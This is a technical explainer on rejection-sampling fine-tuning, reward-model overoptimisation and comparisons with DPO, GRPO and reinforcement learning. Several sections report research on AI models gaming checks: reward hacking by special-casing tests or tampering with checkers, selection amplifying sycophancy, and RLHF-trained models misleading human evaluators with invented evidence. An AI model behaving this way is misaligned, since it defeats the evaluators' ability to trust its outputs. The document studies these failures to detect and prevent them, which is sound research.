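Collecting new labels between rounds also helps. Gao and colleagues analysed this for reinforcement learning, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. On the same assumptions, retraining the reward model on new labels in each of k rounds divides β by k in the best-of-n formula but leaves α unchanged. New labels thus reduce the damage from responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, but not the loss from random errors. This result supports Meta's practice of retraining its reward models on comparisons of the latest Llama 2 responses.

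### How many labels selection can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once K is well above log M, moving further from the starting model can't bring more improvement, because the labels don't contain enough information to guide it.

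Researchers tested how the number of comparisons, M, affects the gain from selection, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then used them to choose among n candidates, with n up to 8,192. For each M, they recorded the gain at the best n. The square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in this gain for the smallest reward model, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns diminish quickly under both.

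Under the square-root rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons achieves half of its improvement by about 10,000. At the worked budget's 50 cents per pair, those 10,000 cost $5,000, and the other half costs another $145,000. Aouad and colleagues also recommend letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n grows with log n, the number of candidates, n, can rise roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The rule doesn't give a starting value for n, so developers would have to find one by checking the selected responses at several values.

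A softer selection rule can limit the damage when developers don't know where true reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tests soft best-of-n, which chooses a candidate at random but favours higher-scoring ones, much as RSO's acceptance rule does. With a well-chosen setting, true reward reached the same maximum as under ordinary best-of-n and then stayed nearly level instead of falling. The decline under ordinary best-of-n was worse when the reward model was trained on fewer or noisier labels.

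### Labelling what the judge will favour

Developers can also look for the selector's errors before they train on its choices. If the errors are rare in ordinary responses, labelling a random sample will miss them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, which sends human labellers the responses that training is likely to make common.

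The method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's. It considers every reward function f within a set distance of the judge, and the model that training against each one would produce. The chance of choosing a response for labelling is proportional to the highest probability that any of these models gives it:

$$\rho^*(x) \propto \max_{f} P_f(x)$$

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that this minimises the worst-case ratio of a trained model's probability of writing a response to the probability that people label it. In practice, developers first train a trial model against the uncorrected judge. They sample responses from it and keep each one with a probability that is higher for responses the trial model rarely writes. People label the kept responses, and developers correct the judge, then train the real model from the original starting point.

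The researchers tested this on medical notes written from transcripts of consultations. A judge model rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. Only 1.6% of the starting model's notes had three or more invented details, so a random sample of eight would include such a note about 12% of the time. The researchers had a stronger model rewrite the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, then used DPO to train the note-writing model against the corrected judge.

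| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both versions used eight labels, so the difference came from which notes received them. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the labels and the quality scores in place of physicians, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with human experts.

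A second test involved sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong. A model answered general-knowledge questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and it chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising against a judge that rewarded agreement raised this error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers left the rate above 33%, while 256 labels on envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%. The test allowed only two answers per question and calculated the effect of training exactly, which is much simpler than training a model on free text.

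Rejection sampling makes a rough version of this check easy because the selected responses exist before training. In the example with one flawed response in a thousand, checking 50 random candidates would find the flaw 5% of the time, compared with 96% for checking 50 responses that the reward model had picked from sets of 64. The rough check may miss lesser faults if the judge overrates several kinds of response to different degrees. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that such cases required their extra weighting towards rare responses.

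### Common faults that score well

A fault that is already common can spread even when there are only two candidates. Suppose the tenant writes that the deadline for ringing the housing office is 24 March and asks if that is right. The model has ten possible replies, all equally likely, and four of them wrongly agree. The selector gives five replies a score of 9 and the other five a score of 6, and it breaks ties at random. Its effect depends on where the four sycophantic replies fall:

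| Sycophantic replies scoring 9 | Sycophantic replies scoring 6 | Sycophantic, one candidate | Best of two | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 40% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 3 | 40% | 30% | 22.5% |

With two candidates, the chance that at least one scores 9 is ¾. In the first row, 60% of replies scoring 9 and 20% of those scoring 6 are sycophantic, so the best of two is sycophantic ¾ × 60% + ¼ × 20% = 50% of the time.

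Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove the general version. The two researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, define η(s) as the share of responses with score s that have the fault. The share among selected responses is the average of η over the highest score in each set:

$$P(\text{fault in the pick}) = E\big[\eta(s_{\max})\big]$$

Increasing the number of candidates, n, pushes the highest score up. If η never falls as the score rises, a larger n can't make the fault rarer. If η never rises, selection can't make the fault more common. The theorem gives no general answer when η rises over part of the scale and falls over another. The theorem is useful because developers can estimate η from a small labelled sample before training.

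### Tests with deliberately faulty models

Africa and Mani also tested whether this relationship predicts what happens after fine-tuning. They deliberately trained open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults:

- Reward hacking means cheating the way a task is scored, for example by writing code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem.
- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour on many subjects after training on narrow bad examples, in this case risky financial advice.
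- The spurious correlation was a tendency to treat the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign of a high rating.
- The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to problems about greatest common divisors.

The 602 main runs covered seven methods that encourage a model to agree with itself. In five of them, the model produced training responses for SFT. Two of the five picked one of three candidates, as rejection sampling does. Self-Confidence scored candidates by the model's own average log-probability per token. Diverse-Decoding generated candidates in three ways and used a separate ranking model to choose among them.

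In a separate test, an independently trained Skywork reward model selected the responses. Another test used no selection, and the model trained on one response per prompt that it had generated at temperature 0. The figures are average percentage-point changes in how often the fault appeared, for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

| Fault | One unselected response | Self-Confidence | Diverse-Decoding | Skywork reward model |
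|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −2.8 | −27.7 | −6.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Spurious correlation | +1.2 | +2.2 | −3.9 | +1.7 |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | +4.2 | −1.7 | +1.5 |

Reward hacking fell under every method, including training on unselected responses, so selection can't explain the whole drop. Sycophancy rose on average under four of the five methods in the main runs, and under the Skywork reward model it fell in only two of twenty runs. Sycophancy did not rise on average when the model trained on unselected responses.

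The evidence that selection causes sycophancy is weak. The gap between the Skywork result and the unselected one is only 2.2 points, and results varied widely between runs. Even with unselected responses, sycophancy fell in only six of twenty runs, although the average change was slightly negative. The unselected responses were also generated at temperature 0, while most of the selection methods sampled at higher temperatures. Training on a random candidate from the same set, as in Lambert's control, would have removed the temperature difference.

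Africa and Mani found that scores mostly failed to predict faults. When they sorted candidates into ten groups by score, the share with the fault usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between groups. In that case, the theorem predicts that selection will have little effect, yet some faults changed a great deal after training. When they varied the number of candidates in tests of reward hacking on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using just one often worked as well as using more. They therefore attribute much of the effect to training on self-generated text, whose overall distribution differs from the model's usual output. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' programming gains from unchecked responses.

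The starting model also mattered. Averaged over the five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 points in the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Rejection sampling usually starts from a model that has had some SFT, so the second result is probably the better guide. Model size could also reverse the findings. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. Each combination of model and method had only one run at that size, but the result gives developers a reason to test for faults again after training, at the size they plan to release.

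### Persuasive errors and human selectors

The theorem applies equally when people score the responses. If they tend to rate responses higher when they contain certain errors, choosing the highest-rated response will make those errors more common.

Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out errors in the labels, because it treats the large reward model's labels as the truth. They mention a robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, using feedback from people who could see only how the movement looked. Text annotators have a similar difficulty when they rely on shortcuts, as Ziegler and colleagues' annotators may have done when judging copied sentences.

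*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of training that rewards apparent correctness. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests.

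The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people typically checked programs with two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' errors before training | Evaluators' errors after training |
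|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely changed. On reading questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 41.0% of the earlier answers and 65.1% of the later ones when the reward came from judgements of arguments. When it came from Chatbot Arena votes, approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Their programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong.

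The tasks were hard for people in the time allowed. Even before reinforcement learning, evaluators were wrong on over 40% of the reading questions, compared with the 50% error rate expected from guessing. The models had 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, and reinforcement learning optimizes more strongly than one round of choosing among a few responses. Wen and colleagues therefore show that training on simulated human approval can produce persuasive errors, but not how quickly direct human selection would produce them.

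Repeated human selection could have the same result more slowly. In the earlier example of four proofs, an annotator who preferred the correct one in only 40% of pairs reduced the share of correct proofs in the training data from 20% to 15%. If fine-tuning reproduced the selected proofs exactly, a second round would reduce it to 12% and a third to 9%. Each round would produce proofs that the annotator found more convincing, so approval ratings would improve as the model got worse. Developers would notice the decline only if they used a check that doesn't depend on how convincing a proof looks.

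### Bad reasoning behind correct answers

Programs that check answers can also let faulty responses into the training data. Lu Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce Countdown-Code, a set of mathematical puzzles that a model can either solve or cheat on by tampering with the program that tests the solution. A small fraction of cheating examples in the SFT data was enough to teach a model to cheat.

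Selection may reinforce cheating even if every cheating response is removed. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 forum post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, describes an experiment with programming problems that included incorrect tests. A model could cheat by writing code that treated the incorrect test as a special case. The researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to cheat, sampled ten responses per problem and selected ones that didn't. A judge model screened the responses, and one researcher checked many by hand and removed two or three cheats the judge had missed, leaving 146 examples. The researchers then deleted the instruction to cheat from the prompts and fine-tuned models on the honest responses.

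GPT-4o cheated more after this training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before it, cheated less. But all the models cheated more than they did after training that kept the instruction in the prompt.

The likely explanation is that SFT raises the probability of every token in a response, including the reasoning that leads to the answer. In half of the selected responses, the model mentioned a test case in its reasoning. In 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in one in five it noticed that a test was wrong. The model therefore learned to think about the tests more often, even though every selected response ended with an honest solution. On new problems, this reasoning sometimes led it to cheat.

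The researchers didn't test this explanation directly by training a model on the answers without the reasoning. Some of the effect may also come from statistical traces in the text that only a closely related model would pick up, but these can't explain all of it, because the effect also appeared in models other than the one that wrote the responses.

Ordinary rejection sampling uses the same prompt for sampling and training, so the experiment is most relevant to projects that sample with special instructions and remove them before training. A separate check of the reasoning, like Tencent's, might catch some responses that discuss cheating as an option.

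Changing the prompt can also help developers. In later work on reinforcement learning, Azarbal and colleagues reversed the change. They had the model write responses under instructions that discouraged bad behaviour, then trained it on those responses with more permissive prompts. Developers using rejection sampling could similarly forbid cheating during sampling and leave that instruction out of the training data.

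## Comparison with preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

When a selector picks one of eight candidates, rejection sampling trains the model on that one and discards the other seven. DPO and reinforcement learning also use the rejected candidates in training. Even so, the first step of rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the same as a step of reinforcement learning.

### The first update

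Let a response's reward be 1 if the selector accepts it and 0 if not. The average reward is then the share of the model's responses that pass, and reinforcement learning tries to raise it. Its slope with respect to the model's weights is

$$\nabla E[r] = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla P(y \mid x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,r(y)\,\nabla \log P(y \mid x)$$

The second form follows because the slope of log P is the slope of P divided by P. It is an average over the model's own responses, so n sampled candidates can estimate it:

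$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\nabla \log P(y_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{accepted}} \nabla \log P(y_i \mid x)$$

Researchers call this a policy gradient, where the "policy" is the model that acts. Rejected candidates have a reward of 0, so they add nothing to the gradient. Since the SFT loss is −log P, SFT on the accepted candidates moves the weights in the same direction, and only the size of the step differs.

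Suppose the model produces each of the four summaries 25% of the time, and the selector accepts A and C. If the model's only weights were one score per summary, a policy-gradient step of size 1 would raise the scores of A and C by 0.125 and lower those of B and D by 0.125. An SFT step of the same size would raise and lower the same scores by 0.25.

The match with the policy gradient is exact when developers keep every accepted response. If they keep only one per prompt, every prompt with at least one accepted response counts equally, whether its candidates pass 10% or 90% of the time, so hard prompts have more influence than under the policy gradient. When an annotator picks the best of four responses, the pick has a reward of 1, and the first update raises the chance that the model's response would be picked over three others from the starting model.

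### Later updates and rejected candidates

The policy gradient averages over responses from the current model, but after one update the existing candidates come from an earlier version. Reinforcement learning then needs either new candidates or a correction that multiplies each candidate's weight by its current probability divided by its probability when sampled. For example, if a response's probability rose from 1% to 2%, its weight would double. Ordinary SFT makes no such correction. It trains on the same accepted responses, often several times, and gives each the same weight.

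Rejection sampling also never trains the model to avoid rejected candidates. Summary D reads like A except that it gives the deadline as 24 March. SFT on A makes the shared wording more likely and "March" less likely. If the probability of the shared wording doubles while the chance of "March" falls from 50% to 40%, D becomes 60% more probable. Training that also penalised D would cancel much of the increase for the shared wording while still teaching the model to prefer A's month to "March".

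Reinforcement learning usually penalises low-reward responses by subtracting a baseline, such as the candidates' average reward, from every reward. Averaged over very many fresh samples from the model, this doesn't change the direction of the update, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1 and so can't all rise together. With only a few candidates per prompt, however, the baseline makes the update less noisy.

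Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train R1, takes its baseline from each group of candidates. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) explains that this removes the need for a value model, a second network that PPO trains to predict rewards. GRPO gives each candidate the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}$$

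With eight candidates and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the weights are:

| Correct candidates | Weight of each correct one | Weight of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO strongly raises the probability of a rare correct candidate and strongly lowers that of a rare incorrect one. When all eight candidates for a prompt are correct, the prompt provides no training signal for GRPO, whereas rejection sampling may keep all eight.

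### A controlled test on counting problems

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, compared the two methods using the same prompts and the same verifier. Each problem gives a range of integers, some filters and transformations, and a final operation. A simple one might ask for the integers from 7 to 32 that are divisible by 7, multiplied by 3 and added up, which gives 210. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without instruction training, on three sets of prompts:

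- 100 easy problems, which the model solved in at least six of eight attempts
- 100 problems of mixed difficulty
- a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the model solved in one to seven of eight attempts, the only ones from which GRPO could learn at the start

For rejection sampling, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each problem from the starting model, then trained it on all the correct ones. GRPO generated 64 new answers at each of 300 steps. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for rejection sampling on each set of prompts, but used an existing GRPO recipe almost unchanged. Poor tuning of rejection sampling is therefore unlikely to explain GRPO's lead. The figures are averages over three training runs, tested on 300 new problems, of which the starting model solved 67.3%.

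| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

One round of rejection sampling hardly changed the model's accuracy. On the curated problems, GRPO had more data, with 19,200 answers to rejection sampling's 14,016. On the easy and mixed problems, both methods had 19,200 answers, and GRPO still led by 8 to 9 points. Chaudhry planned only the curated comparison before training and added the other two comparisons after seeing the test results.

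GRPO's gains came mostly on hard problems. The starting model solved 29.0% of these, compared with 23.3% to 29.7% for the models trained by rejection sampling and 40.7% to 58.0% for those trained with GRPO. But given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the starting model solved 98% of them at least once, slightly more than the GRPO models. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

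Restricting rejection sampling to the curated problems lowered accuracy by 2.7 points compared with the full mixed set, although Chaudhry had predicted that it would recover most of GRPO's lead. GRPO's lead therefore didn't come simply from ignoring problems that were too easy or too hard.

Three rounds of rejection sampling, each using new answers from the latest model, reached 70.1% on the curated problems. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. The remaining difference may come from failed answers, from 300 refreshes instead of three, from a higher learning rate or from the extra answers. Even the 3.2-point gain is uncertain, because testing the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

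Answers longer than 4,352 tokens counted as wrong, which lowered GRPO's scores more because its models produced longer answers. GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points if every cut-off answer from rejection sampling had been right and every one from GRPO had been wrong. On a separate set of larger problems, so many GRPO answers hit the limit that Chaudhry drew no conclusion.

The experiment covers one synthetic task and one small model. Its version of rejection sampling kept every correct answer, so only 595 of the 7,961 training examples from the mixed set came from hard problems. Lee and Liang had already found on mathematics problems that keeping one passing answer per question worked better than keeping them all. Limiting the number of answers kept per problem might have helped most on the hard problems, where GRPO gained most.

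### Sampling from the current model

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found almost no gap. They drew on about 860,000 mathematics problems with known answers. In each iteration, the current model generated four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and the methods differed in how they used those answers for training. Their RAFT++ method adds to RAFT the correction for stale samples described above and clipping, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability too far from its value when the answer was sampled.

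| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

On average across three mathematics tests, RAFT, which learns only from correct answers, nearly matched PPO on the Qwen model, and RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. The correction helped only when combined with clipping, and without clipping the model did worse than with plain RAFT.

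These results are consistent with Chaudhry's if fresh samples matter more than rejected ones. Xiong and colleagues sampled from the latest model in every iteration, whereas Chaudhry's main comparison gave rejection sampling a single set of answers from the starting model. The partial recovery over three rounds fits this explanation. But the experiments also differed in the number of problems (860,000 versus at most 100), the models and the task. Nobody has tested rejection sampling on the counting problems with new answers at every step. Chaudhry doesn't consider the two results contradictory.

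Frequent refreshing is hard when people select the answers. Xiong and colleagues generated 4,096 answers per iteration. At 25 cents per response, the rate in the worked budget, human judgments would cost about $1,000 per iteration, or $100,000 for a hundred iterations. Training would also stop at each iteration to wait for the labels. Developers who pay people to select answers will usually run closer to Chaudhry's one or three rounds.

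Learning only from accepted answers also limited later improvement when the samples were fresh. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. By then, the RAFT++ model's answers had become much less varied, leaving it fewer new lines of reasoning to discover. Raising the upper limit on updates from 20% to 28% kept answers more varied and improved the later results.

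Training on rejected answers did not always help either. Xiong and colleagues tested a plain policy gradient that gave correct answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. The largest improvement came from dropping problems where all four answers were wrong. Training on such a problem makes those four answers less likely without showing the model a better one. GRPO ignores these problems automatically, as rejection sampling does when a verifier rejects every candidate. The researchers attribute most of GRPO's advantage over the plain policy gradient to ignoring these problems, and little to dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

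### Adding rejected candidates to SFT

Developers could try to use rejected candidates in SFT by giving them negative weights, but the loss would then have no lower limit. With a weight of −0.2, a rejected response of probability p adds 0.2 log p to the loss, which keeps falling as p approaches zero. The slope with respect to p is 0.2/p, so it grows from 2 at p = 0.1 to 200 at p = 0.001. Training therefore pushes harder against the response as it becomes less likely, and eventually damages what the model has learned from good responses.

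Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, at Huawei, replace the logarithm with the probability itself for rejected responses:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{accepted}} r \log P(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{\text{rejected}} r\,P(y \mid x)$$

When a rejected response has r = −0.2, the second term adds 0.2p to the loss. The slope of this penalty with respect to p is always 0.2, and the loss can't fall without limit. A long response has such a small probability that applying the penalty to the whole response would hardly affect the weights, so any strong effect would have to come from applying it token by token.

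The Huawei researchers sampled eight answers to each of 3,000 problems from the MATH dataset and trained three models on them. The figures are average accuracies on seven tests.

| Model | Start | Rejection sampling | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.0% | 45.8% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 44.3% |

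RIFT also beat rejection sampling by 1.8 to 3.9 points on a second set of problems. Changing the weight of wrong answers from −0.2 to −0.8 made little difference. But RIFT used different software and a learning rate one-fifth that of rejection sampling, so the rejected answers may not account for the whole gain. The large lead on the smallest model is particularly doubtful, because it shrank to under 2 points on the second set.

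### DPO and the losing response

DPO learns from both responses in every comparison. Each update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, by an amount that depends on how badly the model currently ranks them. If the model already strongly favours the winner, the pair has little effect.

The DPO loss depends only on how likely the winning response is relative to the losing one, so it can fall while both become less likely. If the winner's probability halves and the loser's falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the ratio between them still rises fivefold. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the failure to raise the winner's probability enough as a known weakness. One remedy is to add the SFT loss on the winner, which is the only loss that rejection sampling uses.

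In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested how much each response in a preference pair contributes. They took about 41,600 prompts with responses from several models, had a reward model rank five responses to each prompt, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairs. The starting model won 12.7% of the time on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test scored by a judge model with a correction for length.

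| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, best response against worst | 36.5% |
| DPO, best response against second best | 33.6% |
| DPO, second-worst response against worst | 25.8% |
| SFT on the best response only | 35.8% |

The quality of the preferred response mattered far more than that of the rejected one, and SFT on the preferred responses alone did nearly as well as DPO. DPO had a clearer advantage on other tests, including one of truthfulness, where it scored 62.2% with best-against-worst pairs and SFT scored 57.1%. The responses came from other models, some of which probably produced better responses than the model being trained. Training on these can improve a model more than training on the best of its own responses, so the result probably makes rejection sampling look better than it is.

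Pan and colleagues also prove that when the winners are fixed and the losers are fresh samples from the current model, DPO with a small β is approximately SFT on the winners with a KL penalty. This is because the gradient from lowering the log-probability of the model's own random samples averages to zero, which is also why a baseline doesn't change the expected policy gradient. A loser adds information when it shows a particular fault.

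A team that has paid annotators to pick the best of eight candidates can use the picks for both rejection sampling and DPO, because the best response can be paired with each of the other seven. The annotator doesn't need to rank those seven. Pan and colleagues cite earlier tests in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

### Tests with human preferences

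The experiments with verifiers have an exact standard of success, whereas human preferences are relative and noisy. When an annotator picks response A, response C counts as rejected even though it is complete and correct, and GRPO would lower the probability of C along with that of D.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, ran a controlled comparison using reward models trained on human choices between summaries and between chat responses. RAFT trained on the best of n fresh candidates. They compared it with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that weights each candidate by its reward minus the average of the others. For four candidates with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, RLOO's weights are +0.43, +0.17, −0.23 and −0.37, while RAFT's are 1, 0, 0 and 0. DPO trained directly on the human comparisons. GPT-4 judged the results against reference responses:

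| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Chat, Pythia | Chat, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, n = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, n = 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO, n = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, n = 2 | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

Learning from all the fresh candidates was only somewhat better than learning from the accepted ones alone, as in Xiong and colleagues' experiment. The average gap was 2.4 points with four candidates and 5.3 with two. RAFT with four candidates beat DPO in every column, but with two it beat DPO only on summaries. PPO's poor scores are weak evidence about PPO in general, because the Llama model trained with it had collapsed into giving answers that averaged 16.5 tokens on the chat task.

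Ahmadian and colleagues found that adding strong random noise to the rewards reduced RAFT's performance more than RLOO's. RAFT trains only on the candidate with the highest reward, so one wrong pick spoils the whole training example. RLOO can penalise good responses by mistake, but it spreads the error over several candidates.

RAFT did much worse against DPO in the experiments on RSO, where Liu and colleagues at Google gave it only one round of samples. On summaries, DPO trained directly on human comparisons won 67.7% of the time, compared with 54% for RAFT. On chat prompts, the two were close, at 24.0% for DPO and 25% for RAFT. But DPO reached 39.6% on chat when it trained on pairs sampled from the starting model and labelled by a reward model. When the responses came from the same source, training on the losing responses as well gave a clear advantage.

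With reward models based on human preferences, as with verifiers, rejection sampling therefore seems to come close to reinforcement learning when it keeps sampling from the current model, and to fall behind when it samples only once. The evidence is older and weaker than for verifiers, and comes from small models and automated judges. It also doesn't cover training on responses that people picked themselves. The nearest test is AlpacaFarm, where reinforcement learning did far better than supervised fine-tuning on the human-preferred response in each pair.

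### Practical advantages of rejection sampling

Rejection sampling needs only a program that generates text, a selector and ordinary SFT code, and developers can run them at different times. PPO may need four models in memory: the model being trained, a copy of the starting model, the reward model and the value model. DPO needs the first two. In the Huawei tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, memory use peaked at 18 GB for rejection sampling and 43 GB for DPO. Rejection sampling becomes less simple if developers generate new candidates after every update.

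Developers still choose rejection sampling for its simplicity. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, trained small agents by alternating two steps. The first improved the program that manages the agent's tools and instructions, and the second trained the model on its own successful attempts, with new attempts from each updated version. For the second step, they chose rejection sampling, one of a family of methods that earlier researchers had recommended as simpler and more stable than policy gradients. On competition mathematics, this training alone raised accuracy from below 1% to 15.4%. At the start, 96% of responses reached the length limit. Only attempts that finished within the limit could be correct, so the model learned to write shorter ones, and the share that reached the limit fell to 31%. Kim and colleagues didn't compare this method with GRPO.

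With rejection sampling, developers can also read the training data before the model trains on it, as RAFT did to remove stray emoji. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses and trains on them in the same run, so such a fault may be widespread before anyone notices.

Rejection sampling is useful between stages of reinforcement learning, even for developers who prefer reinforcement learning for the largest gains. Meta added PPO after rejection sampling for the later versions of Llama 2 Chat, and DeepSeek used rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning for R1. Pausing between stages gives annotators time to read a fixed set of responses, which would be hard while the model was changing at every step.
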